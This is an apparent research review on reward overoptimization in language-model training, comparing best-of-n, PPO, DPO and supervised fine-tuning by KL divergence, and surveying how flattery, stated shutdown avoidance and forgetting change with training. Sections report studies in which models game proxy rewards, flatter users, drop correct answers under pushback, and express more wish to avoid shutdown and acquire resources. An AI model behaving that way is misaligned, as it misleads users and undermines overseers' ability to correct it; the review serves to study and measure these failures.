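As KL increased, the model improved and later declined more slowly with PPO than with best-of-n, so Gao and colleagues warned against using KL to compare methods. Their explanation is that best-of-n searches only close to the starting model, because it only picks among answers that model wrote, while each PPO step starts from the model the previous step produced.

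This goes against the simplest version of the amount view. If a developer found that best-of-n peaks at some KL and stopped PPO there, PPO would probably have gained much less. Using PPO's results to choose a KL for best-of-n is more dangerous, because PPO could still be improving at a KL well past the best-of-n peak.

KL did work well for comparisons within a single method. Gao and colleagues also optimized a 6-billion-parameter model against the same proxies. It gained less than the smaller model because it began with better answers, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

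When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty in PPO, gold reward still depended only on KL. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller KL, where gold reward was about the same as in an unpenalized run passing through that KL. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping, limiting how far the model moved along the curve without raising the curve. They caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

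Gao and colleagues also use the RL formula to estimate how much fresh feedback would help. Suppose a developer splits training into $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model on new comparisons before each one. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances $d$ add up, the gain increases by $\beta d \log k$. The peak moves to $k$ times the distance, or $k^2$ times the KL, so two stages would allow four times as much KL. They did not test this estimate, and it can't hold for arbitrarily many stages. If it holds for a few stages, the KL at which PPO starts to do damage depends on how often the reward model is updated.

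### Proxy reward as the measure of pressure

Best-of-n and PPO looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues measured optimization pressure by proxy reward instead of KL divergence. This supports the view that failures depend on how hard a model is optimized, if that means how strongly the method has selected for the score.

The match was still imperfect. At first, PPO needed a larger increase in proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. Later it overtook best-of-n and peaked at a higher gold reward. So a developer who used the best stopping point for best-of-n would stop PPO too early.

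In the penalty experiments, PPO with a penalty earned more proxy reward at a given KL than PPO without one, but no more gold reward. So before the peak, a penalized run has lower gold reward than an unpenalized run with the same proxy reward. KL is a better guide to quality than proxy reward when comparing PPO runs with different penalties, but a worse one when comparing PPO with best-of-n, so neither predicts quality in every case.

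Proxy reward is also harder to model. Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for how it grows with KL.

### The same test with open models and ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with open models. They optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences, as the gold standard. In many runs, they flipped a quarter of the comparison labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

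Both methods followed the same overall pattern as before, but over very different KL ranges. Best-of-12,500 reaches only about 8.4 nats, and generating and scoring the answers for 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU hours. Most PPO runs stayed below 150 on the researchers' KL scale, and some exceeded 150. The researchers estimated KL differently for the two methods, so the two scales are not exactly comparable.

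They mainly asked whether using several reward models could prevent overoptimization. They trained five proxy reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined the scores in three ways. The first takes the average, and the second, worst-case optimization, takes the lowest score. The third subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average, which lowers the reward for answers that the models score very differently.

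Suppose four models score an answer 1 and the fifth scores it 6, while all five score a second answer 1.5. The first answer has the higher average, 2 to 1.5, but the lower worst-case score, 1 to 1.5. With a variance weight of 0.5, the first answer's score falls to 0 and the second's stays at 1.5. Both cautious rules therefore rank the first answer lower, because only one model overrates it.

Coste and colleagues found that the cautious rules eliminated overoptimization with best-of-n over the range they tested. All three ensembles raised final gold reward above that of single reward models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, but averaging still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. With a single reward model, PPO needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent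 overoptimization, and that penalty removed much of the improvement.

The ensembles changed the reward but not the optimization methods, and the decline in quality shrank or disappeared. In one longer test, PPO ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000 with ensembles and a small penalty, and quality stayed close to its best. Whether long optimization does harm therefore depends largely on what the reward favours. The method also mattered, since PPO needed a penalty where best-of-n did not.

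Best-of-n and PPO also failed differently when optimized against a single reward model. When Coste and colleagues asked for the closest airport to Seattle, best-of-12,500 gave a short answer that named the right airport but added an irrelevant flight from San Francisco. PPO's answer repeated many times that the airport was a major hub. The researchers report that best-of-n typically produced poor and sometimes invented content, while PPO produced long, repetitive text.

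Best-of-n can only return answers the starting model would write, so it is unlikely to return extreme repetition, while PPO can learn to produce it every time. But these samples come from the end of each run, when PPO had probably moved further from the starting model than best-of-n had, which may explain part of the difference.

### Direct preference methods also peak and decline

DPO has no separate reward model to overoptimize, but models trained with it still give worse answers if training goes too far. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of the penalty setting $\beta$ for each combination of model size and method, and measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

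For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. In runs with loose limits on KL, the 6.9-billion-parameter models usually performed best after a quarter of a pass through the data. After that, KL kept rising while the summaries got worse. Similar patterns appeared with a Gemma model and with a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness.

DPO and SLiC performed about the same, while IPO usually ended at a lower KL for the same $\beta$ and was less prone to overoptimization. At 6.9 billion parameters, IPO showed little or no decline. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) compared variants of the offline loss and found closer agreement, with the variants reaching similar peak quality at a similar KL and then declining. Its results for different values of $\beta$ also fell along a smooth curve, which suggests that a developer could reach a given KL and win rate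 with many values of $\beta$ by training for the right number of steps. Among these methods, equal KL usually means roughly equal quality, though IPO may be an exception.

The size of the trained model made a large difference in the summarization experiments. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further in KL than the larger ones at the same settings and began to decline almost immediately. Gao and colleagues had found that the size of the optimized model hardly affected the KL at the peak, while larger reward models helped. The two results are probably compatible, because a model trained with DPO also serves as its own reward model, so a larger one should help in the same way as a larger reward model does in PPO.

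Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also fitted the RL formula to their results, with win rates in place of gold reward. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the RL formula. The results therefore don't show which law direct preference methods follow. Even if the RL formula fitted perfectly, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ could differ from PPO's, so the peaks could still be at very different KLs.

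Preference data often favour longer answers, so they also tested how well an answer's length predicted its implicit reward. Length predicted it best for the smallest models and, at every size, for the tightest KL budgets. They suggest that a model with little capacity or a tight KL budget relies more on simple features. If so, a tight KL limit can make a model depend more on length even though it keeps the model closer to its reference. Correcting the training objective for length changed the curve but didn't stop the decline, and may have made it worse.

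### Online and offline training at equal KL

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training with the same IPO loss, changing only where the answers came from. The offline model trained on a fixed set of labeled pairs. The online model trained on its own answers, as in on-policy DPO, and a preference model trained on the same labeled pairs ranked those answers.

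The researchers measured KL from the supervised model at many checkpoints and used a gold preference model to compare each checkpoint's answers with those of a fixed reference policy. On four datasets, both online and offline training improved and then declined as KL grew. Online training generally gave better answers at the same KL and reached a higher peak on all four, even though the researchers used one fixed, lightly tuned group of settings for it and pooled the results of many settings for offline training.

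The methods share a reference model, a loss and a source of human feedback, but follow different curves. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* describes the problem as an inefficient use of the KL budget. The offline loss rewards the model for moving away from its reference whenever the predicted improvement outweighs the KL term. If that prediction is wrong, the KL divergence increases but the model doesn't improve.

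Tang and colleagues also investigated why online training did better. Neither more varied data nor better answers in the dataset convincingly explained the gap. Offline models were better than online ones at picking the preferred answer from a pair, but they wrote worse answers. The gap persisted with a different kind of loss and with larger models. The most reliable way to improve offline training was to generate the training pairs from a model close to the starting one, which resembles the first stage of online training.

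One of the four datasets was Anthropic's harmlessness data, the closest thing to a safety test in these experiments. The online version peaked higher there too, but by less than on summarization and helpfulness. The score came from a preference model that picked the better of two answers, so it doesn't measure how often either version would help with a dangerous request. The experiment didn't include PPO, because PPO needs fresh samples by design and has no obvious offline version.

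### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Best-of-n gets more reward than PPO at the same KL divergence, which is a reason to train a model to reproduce what best-of-n would return. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025) did this with Google's Gemma models in *BOND* (best-of-N distillation).

Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-n is the exact solution of a KL-penalized RL problem. If the starting model's answers rarely repeat, the reward in that problem is the logarithm of an answer's percentile, and the penalty strength is $1/(n-1)$. Moving an answer from the 1st to the 10th percentile raises this reward by about 2.3, while moving it from the 50th to the 99th raises it by only 0.7. Best-of-n therefore puts more weight on avoiding bad answers than on finding exceptional ones. They conjecture that this makes it more resistant to reward hacking than ordinary RL.

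Training directly on a large $n$ takes a lot of compute, so the method repeatedly imitates best-of-2 instead. It samples two answers from a slowly updated copy of the model, called the anchor, and pulls the model towards the better one. It also penalizes the model's own answers when they score below both. As the anchor follows the model, the effect of these steps compounds to match that of a much larger $n$.

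In an early test on summarization, repeated imitation with small $n$ followed essentially the same curve of reward against KL as direct imitation of best-of-4, best-of-8 and best-of-16, and kept moving along it. The choice between repeated and direct imitation made no difference here, as the amount view predicts, but all of these runs targeted versions of the same best-of-n policy.

Sessa and colleagues then compared the repeated version with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm simpler than PPO, on a Gemma model with 7 billion parameters. They ran REINFORCE with four penalty strengths, from 0.001 to 1. At a given KL divergence, their method reached a higher reward than REINFORCE did with any of the four. They also report better results for their method in side-by-side comparisons and on public benchmarks.

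The curves in this comparison plot the same reward that the models were trained to maximize. They show that the imitation method gets more of that reward at a given KL, but they can't show where true quality peaks. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty also produced more proxy reward at a given KL, with no measurable gain in gold reward. Part of the imitation method's advantage could likewise be a gain in proxy reward alone.

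Details of the training procedure also shifted the curve. When the researchers kept the same reward function and basic method but updated the anchor a little at every step instead of replacing it every 50 steps, reward rose at the same rate but KL rose much more slowly. A comparison between two algorithms therefore partly reflects how well each was implemented.

### The limit set by the preference data

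The experiments so far leave open what determines the KL at which extra optimization stops paying off. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, relate it to the amount of preference data. Their result is that the achievable gain in gold reward scales as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the KL budget.

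Their theory assumes a large pool of possible answers. The answers' gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For each prompt, a random fraction $p$ of the answers is relevant. The system chooses a relevant answer using $M$ earlier comparisons, while keeping its KL divergence from a starting policy within $K$ nats. The starting policy is independent of the rewards.

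The limit from the KL budget follows from a standard inequality, which says that for any positive number $t$, the average gain is at most

$$\frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Best-of-n roughly reaches this limit, since the best of $n$ normal draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above average for large $n$, and the KL is roughly $\log n$. This also explains why gold reward grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ in the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves.

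The limit from the data arises because a set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so the system can do no better than pick the best of those it has information about. The average gain is then at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a policy that come within a constant factor of the combined limit, and the result still holds if the labels are noisy.

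The useful KL budget is therefore about $\log(pM)$, which grows very slowly with data. With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 0.01$, the data limit corresponds to about 8.7 nats. Ten times as many comparisons raise it to 11 nats but increase the largest possible gain by only 12%. In theory, more KL can't help beyond that budget, but quality would level off rather than fall if the proxy made the best possible use of the comparisons. The decline must come from errors that a real reward model adds.

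Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the peak gold reward for best-of-n, with $n$ up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, formulas based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ explained 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation, too close to tell apart. Formulas based on $\sqrt{M}$ and $M$ explained 80.3% and 57.1%. For the larger proxies with clean labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better than all the alternatives.

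Aouad and colleagues repeated the test with the tilted policy, and the fits were almost the same, at 99.1% for the smallest proxy. The same law describes how peak quality grows with data for both best-of-n and the tilted policy. But neither method is PPO, and they did not train a policy with either one. They approximated the tilted policy by reweighting the same 8,192 answers per prompt that they used for best-of-n, all written by the starting model. Both methods could therefore only choose among those answers, and neither could drift in the way that made PPO use so much more KL in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Aouad and colleagues leave the test with trained policies to future work.

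## Do self-preservation, power-seeking and flattery grow with more optimization?

The curves of answer quality against KL divergence don't measure flattery or self-preservation. Several studies have followed such dispositions through training, but they mostly count training steps or compare stages of training, which is a weaker test than comparing models at the same KL divergence.

### Test questions written by models

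The best-known of these studies is Perez and colleagues' *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), from Anthropic. Writing test questions by hand is slow, so they built 154 datasets by having language models write the questions and filter out poor ones. In a typical test, the model reads a statement, such as one expressing a wish to keep running, and answers whether it would say the same. Crowdworkers rated the questions as highly relevant and agreed with 90–100% of the labels.

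They then tested models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, after zero to 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). With more steps, the models expressed a greater desire to avoid being shut down and stronger political views on gun rights and immigration. Larger models also expressed more desire to acquire resources and to preserve their current goals, but model size does not measure optimization, because each size has its own reference model.

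Flattery did not depend on the number of RLHF steps. In the questions that test for it, a user introduces themselves, describes their views and asks the model to choose between two positions. Large pretrained models already tended to choose the user's side, and RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency.

In Perez and colleagues' tests, stated shutdown avoidance rose with training while flattery stayed about the same. This pattern does not fit well with an argument that some AI safety researchers have made online. They argue that people who compare answers can reward only what they recognize, so they may reward an answer that misleads them but would reject an open attempt to gain power. On this view, preference training should make models more deceptive but not more power-seeking. Critics replied that preference training could still fail to remove power-seeking learned earlier, and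 that a reward model may favor answers no person would have chosen.

### What a rising curve can show

If shutdown avoidance rises with the number of reinforcement learning steps, the cause could be how far the model has moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, or something specific to reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling would produce the same rise at the same KL in the first case but not in the second, so a curve over training steps can't distinguish the two. The preference model could also be rewarding statements that express a wish to avoid shutdown, in which case a different preference model would produce a different curve from the same number of steps. Steps also don't translate simply into KL, as Gao and colleagues found in their PPO runs.

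### Newer models

No one seems to have published a rerun of the shutdown and power-seeking questions across RL steps on models from 2025 or 2026. But in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) put the flattery questions to three open model families whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. The table shows how often each checkpoint took the user's side, where 50% would be neutral.

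| Model | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Preference training, which used DPO for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 and a related method for SmolLM3, raised flattery noticeably only in Tülu 3. The largest increase in OLMo 3 came afterwards, from reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, which doesn't reward the model for pleasing anyone. Across these questions and two other flattery benchmarks, preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

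Supervised fine-tuning matters here because KL divergence is usually measured from the model it produces. If that reference model already flatters users, a later method can leave the flattery in place without adding any KL. However, the result doesn't rule out human preferences as a cause, because models that had gone through preference training wrote much of the supervised data, as Yang, Zehr and colleagues acknowledge.

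Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) got a different result on the same OLMo 3 model in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. By their measure, agreement with the user more than doubled during DPO and persisted through the later reinforcement learning.

The studies may conflict because they count different things as flattery. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) distinguish deference to a claim in the prompt from capitulation, where a model drops a correct answer because the user objects. They tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. Every pretrained model already deferred to claims, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger described as usually wrong. Capitulation was largely absent before post-training. When a user replied that the answer seemed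 wrong, without giving a reason, post-trained models dropped correct answers more often than their pretrained versions.

Yao and colleagues also found a problem with measuring sycophancy by counting changed answers. A user's suggestion changes the answer only if it outweighs the model's lead for its original answer. If a model favors the correct answer over a wrong one by 1 point in log-odds, a suggestion that adds 2 points to the wrong one changes the answer. If training then raises the lead to 4 points, the same suggestion no longer changes the answer, although it still adds 2 points. In their tests, post-training made the typical lead two to twenty times larger, so a model can look less sycophantic because it has become more confident.

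Neither study supports a fixed effect for each method. In the Tülu 3 lineage, supervised fine-tuning produced the most capitulation and DPO reduced it, while in OLMo 2 capitulation rose through both stages. Blank and colleagues trained 15 DPO models, varying which pair of models generated the preferred and rejected answers. The ratio between the two generating models' sycophancy rates strongly predicted how sycophantic the trained model became. Because every run used DPO, this is good evidence that the content of the data matters, although the runs may also have differed in KL divergence.

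### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning against one preference model

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, applied two methods to the same preference model, the one Anthropic used to train Claude 2. For best-of-n, they drew up to 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. They also tested checkpoints from Claude 2's own RL training. They measured three kinds of flattery:

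- Feedback sycophancy is giving warmer comments on a text when the user says they like it.
- Answer sycophancy is changing a factual answer to fit the user's guess.
- Mimicry sycophancy is repeating a user's mistake, such as naming the wrong poet.

Best-of-n sampling reduced answer and mimicry sycophancy, while RL increased feedback and mimicry sycophancy. When RL used a different preference model, feedback and answer sycophancy rose, and mimicry sycophancy showed no clear trend.

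This looks like evidence for the method view, but the comparison is loose. The two methods started from different models, and Sharma and colleagues measure pressure by $n$ for best-of-$n$ and by training progress for RL, without reporting KL for either. By the usual formula, best-of-32 is at most 2.5 nats from its starting model, while the RL run could have moved much further from its own. The effect sizes also can't be compared without a common scale.

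Their best-of-n experiments are a better test of direction. They made a second, "non-sycophantic" scorer by putting a request for truthful answers before each conversation and scoring the result with the same preference model. At the same $n$, this scorer selected less sycophantic answers than the original. The starting model and method were the same, and the KL was about the same unless many answers tied in score.

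They repeated this with $n = 4{,}096$, a KL of about 7.3 nats, on a model they had prompted to agree with users' misconceptions. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers selected by the Claude 2 preference model were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% of those selected by an ideal scorer that always preferred the truth. Ties in the scores would make the true KL smaller, so the ideal scorer could have reduced sycophancy more while changing the model's output distribution less.

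The preference model's faults came partly from people's preferences. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers for features such as politeness and truthfulness, then used the labels to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's views was among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. The preference model chose a persuasive sycophantic answer over a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually chose the correction if it also explained the mistake, though for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time.

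### How the same reward can push flattery both ways

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimization increases flattery. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer agrees with a user's false belief and 0 otherwise. Under the tilted policy, the rate of such answers changes by

$$\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(g(y),\, e^{r(y)/\beta}\right)$$

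and under best-of-n, where $Q(y)$ is the answer's reward percentile, by

$$n\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(g(y),\, Q(y)^{n-1}\right)$$

Both methods increase flattery when flattering answers are overrepresented among the high-scoring ones. If flattering answers score higher on average than corrections, a small amount of optimization makes the tilted policy more flattering. With more optimization, the highest-scoring answers matter most, and the effect on flattery can reverse.

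In an invented example of the reversal, half of a model's answers correct the user, and each scores 1. The other half flatter the user. Most of these score 0, but 1% of all answers are unusually persuasive flattery that scores 4. The table compares best-of-n with the tilted policy at the same true KL.

| KL (nats) | Flattering answers, best-of-n | Flattering answers, tilted policy |
|---|---|---|
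| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.13 | 26.0% ($n=2$) | 39.6% |
| 1.18 | 27.5% ($n=32$) | 51.7% |

At a KL of 1.18 nats, best-of-32 nearly halves flattery, while the tilted policy slightly increases it. Best-of-n uses the ranking of rewards but not their size, so the opposite effects on mimicry in the Claude experiments could arise even with equal KL and an identical reward. However, the different starting models are a simpler explanation.

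In theory, more optimization can also leave flattery unchanged if the reference model almost always corrects the user, because there are then few flattering answers to amplify. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, which stops flattery from rising while keeping the policy as close as possible to the one from ordinary training. In their computational experiments, reward gaps that favored one kind of answer were common, and flattery drifted in every configuration tested.

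### PPO and DPO from the same starting point

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) compared methods more cleanly in *More RLHF, More Trust?*. They first trained three Pythia models (1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters) and Llama-7B with supervised learning on the preferred answers in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They then trained one copy of each resulting model with PPO and another with DPO. The table gives averages over the models.

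| Test | Result after PPO and DPO | Stage responsible for most of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to recognize a wrong action | Down from 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) and 40.3% (DPO) | Supervised training first, then further gains |
| Agreeing with stereotypes | Up from under 40% to over 80% | Supervised training |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | About 25% lower | Supervised training |
| Revealing private information | About 12% higher | PPO and DPO |
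| Toxic text | Little net change | Supervised training raised it, PPO and DPO lowered it |

PPO and DPO mostly changed the models in the same direction, and their effects on wrong actions were nearly the same size. Li and colleagues suggest that sycophancy explains the rise in agreement with stereotypes, because the questions asked whether the model agreed with a biased statement. The tests did not include shutdown or power-seeking.

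The similarity between PPO and DPO fits the amount view only if both methods moved the models equally far, and the paper doesn't report KL divergence. The penalty settings, 0.05 for PPO and 0.1 for DPO, don't determine that distance. The similarity also fits the direction view, since both methods learned from the same preference data. "More RLHF" in the title means another training stage, so the results don't cover a range of optimization amounts that could separate the two explanations.

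The paper does report that the models' text became more predictable during training. For Llama-7B, perplexity, a measure that falls as the model becomes more certain of its next word, fell from 6.10 after supervised training to 5.72 with PPO and 5.94 with DPO. Perplexity is not a substitute for KL, because a model can become more certain whether it favors good or bad answers.

### Do stated dispositions predict behavior?

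What a model says it would do may not match what it would do with real tools. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses a distinction from economics between stated preferences, the principles a model expresses in response to general questions, and revealed preferences, the choices it makes in concrete situations. *Mind the Gap* (2026) studies how the gap between the two changes with the method researchers use to elicit preferences.

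*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared what models said about themselves with how they behaved, and its results are a reason for caution in interpreting answers to the shutdown questions. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior better than its own answers did (0.35 against 0.24 on the paper's measure). A model's answers also matched its own behavior hardly any better than they matched other models' behavior. Larger models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave in general, but no better at identifying their own tendencies. A rise in stated shutdown avoidance during RLHF could therefore mean that training changed how the model describes AI systems, without changing what it would do.

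Other researchers have found that stated values predict behavior in some settings. The objection is also much weaker for flattery, because agreeing with the user's opinion in a test is itself flattery, whereas a statement about shutdown only describes behavior that would happen elsewhere.

Flattery also appears outside multiple-choice tests. When Sharma and colleagues let five AI assistants answer freely, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged it, and suggesting a wrong answer lowered one model's accuracy by up to 27%. Yao and colleagues used multiple choice and checked whether the most probable letter was the one the model then wrote. The two matched at least 98.5% of the time, except in two pretrained models that sometimes wrote no letter. This rules out one problem with multiple choice, but a model might still answer differently after reasoning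 at length.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested actions more directly by making 20 models choose between tasks and then perform the ones they chose. The models tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome, even if it would help the user. The paper calls this covert sycophancy. Preferences were stronger and more coherent in more capable models. Because the paper compares finished models, it doesn't show whether optimizing any one of them further would strengthen the same preferences.

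## Does KL divergence predict what a model forgets, whatever the method?

The studies of flattery and self-preservation mostly counted training steps, but research on forgetting has measured KL for several methods. Fine-tuning a model on a new task often makes it worse at things it could do before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model can also lose its ability to refuse harmful requests this way, so a rule that predicts forgetting for every method might also predict a loss of safety.

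### KL on the new task predicts forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with GRPO. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open model, on math, chemistry questions or tool use, and ran a similar test on a robot-control model. In GRPO, the model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty. For math and chemistry, SFT used correct answers written by stronger models. They trained dozens of models with different settings, then tested each on the new task and on six unrelated benchmarks in areas such as general knowledge and coding.

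GRPO improved the new task with almost no loss elsewhere. Models trained with SFT reached similar accuracy but lost old abilities, most sharply in math, where even small gains came with substantial losses. Larger models of 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off when trained on chemistry with SFT.

To find out what determines how much a model forgets, the researchers needed many runs trained to completion. That takes a lot of compute with language models, so they built a toy version with a small image network that had learned to classify clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. The network answered the parity task by naming a digit, and any digit with the right parity counted as correct. They fine-tuned it on the digits alone and tracked how much it forgot about clothing.

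When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against the forward KL from the starting network, measured on the new task, SFT and RL followed a single curve. A quadratic fit had an $R^2$ of 0.96 for the toy network and 0.71 for the language models. They attribute the weaker fit for the language models to noisy estimates of KL and accuracy. The table shows how well other measures predicted forgetting in the toy setting.

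| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations (L1) | 0.52 |
| Weight change (L1) | 0.34 |

A developer can measure this KL during training without knowing which old abilities are at risk. Pinsker's inequality gives no guarantee about prompts outside the measured set, so the evidence for a link to other tasks is empirical.

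Two equally accurate networks can differ in KL. As an invented example, suppose the starting network, given a 4, is right 80% of the time, with its probability spread evenly over the even digits.

| Network | "0" | Each of 2, 4, 6, 8 | Each odd digit | Correct | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16% | 16% | 4% | 80% | 0 |
| Still spread over the even digits | 19.8% | 19.8% | 0.2% | 99% | 0.43 nats |
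| Trained to answer "0" for every even digit | 95% | 1% | 0.2% | 99% | 2.09 nats |

One of the SFT experiments used labels of the last kind, "0" for every even digit and "1" for every odd one. A different arbitrary labeling changed SFT's trade-off between accuracy and forgetting, but the points still fell on the same KL curve.

The best evidence comes from experiments that used SFT throughout and changed only its training data. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would keep a toy network closest to its starting point and trained on those. SFT then forgot less than RL. In another test, SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting old ones. So SFT doesn't have to forget more than RL, and how much it forgets depends a lot on which answers it learns from.

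The language-model correlation is weaker evidence that KL predicts forgetting whatever the method. RL reached a given accuracy at much lower KL than SFT. If the RL runs cluster at low KL and the SFT runs at high KL, one curve can fit both groups even if the two methods would cause different amounts of forgetting at the same KL.

### Why RL moves less for the same gain

GRPO differs from SFT in two ways that could explain its lower KL. It trains on the current model's own samples, and it lowers the probability of wrong answers. To separate these effects, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training objectives on the chemistry task.

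| | Learns only from correct answers | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Current model's own samples | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Fixed answers from elsewhere | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 REINFORCE, which samples from the current model and applies the supervised loss only to the correct answers, behaved much like GRPO. SimPO, a relative of DPO that compares a good answer with a bad one without a reference model, behaved much like SFT. The two on-policy methods, GRPO and 1–0 REINFORCE, also reached the same accuracy as the other two at a much smaller KL, so the source of the answers mattered more than whether the method learned from wrong ones.

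The theory starts from rejection sampling. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability $p$. If a developer discards its wrong answers, the remaining ones follow the distribution

$$q(y) = \frac{\pi(y)}{p} \;\text{ for correct } y, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi) = \ln\frac{1}{p}$$

Keeping only a model's correct answers gives the always-correct distribution with the smallest reverse KL from the model. For a model that is right a quarter of the time, that KL is about 1.4 nats. With a pass-or-fail reward, each policy-gradient step moves the model towards its own filtered distribution, whereas SFT moves it towards whatever the demonstrations contain. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeated steps converge to the always-correct policy closest to the starting one. The proof assumes a family of policies with a simple geometric structure, which neural networks generally lack. It also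 concerns reverse KL, but forward KL predicted forgetting slightly better.

These results support both the amount view and the method view, depending on what the developer holds fixed. Suppose RL reaches a target accuracy at 0.5 nats and SFT reaches it at 2 nats, and each nat lowers scores on old abilities by 4 points. If the developer trains both models to the target, the RL model loses 2 points and the SFT model loses 8. If the developer stops both at 0.5 nats, each loses 2 points, but the SFT model hasn't reached the target. Once the KL is known, the method adds little to a prediction of forgetting, but it determines how much KL a given gain requires.

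Most developers train until a model does its task well enough, so they will see a difference between methods, though it doesn't always favor RL. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain in quality.

### When RL forgets more than supervised fine-tuning

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same gap on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an equation that reaches a target number. SFT used answers from a 70-billion-parameter model. On Countdown, SFT improved the 8-billion-parameter Llama by 25.5 points but lowered its scores on other tasks by 36.4 points on average. GRPO improved it by 60.4 points with no loss on other tasks. SFT sometimes produced the larger gain, however. On instruction following,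 the 7-billion-parameter Qwen gained 24.2 points with SFT and 17.0 with GRPO, but on other tasks it lost 5.6 points with SFT and 0.2 with GRPO.

Chen and colleagues argue that the gap arises because SFT minimizes forward KL to the ideal policy, while RL minimizes reverse KL. Forward KL favors broad coverage, so a common intuition is that SFT should forget less.

They tested this intuition with two bell curves (Gaussians), one for the old knowledge and one for the new task. They trained the model until it covered 90% of the new curve. When the model was a single bell curve, it had to move or stretch to do this. It lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old knowledge under forward KL (SFT) and 0.70 under reverse KL, so SFT forgot slightly less.

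The order flipped when the model began with two bell curves, one near the old knowledge and the other some distance from the new task. Reverse KL moved the second curve onto the new task and left the first almost unchanged. Forward KL took probability from the first curve to cover the new task, causing a drop of 0.12. A lower learning rate prevented this damage, but the model failed to learn the task. When the researchers placed the new task further away, the model trained with RL also began to forget.

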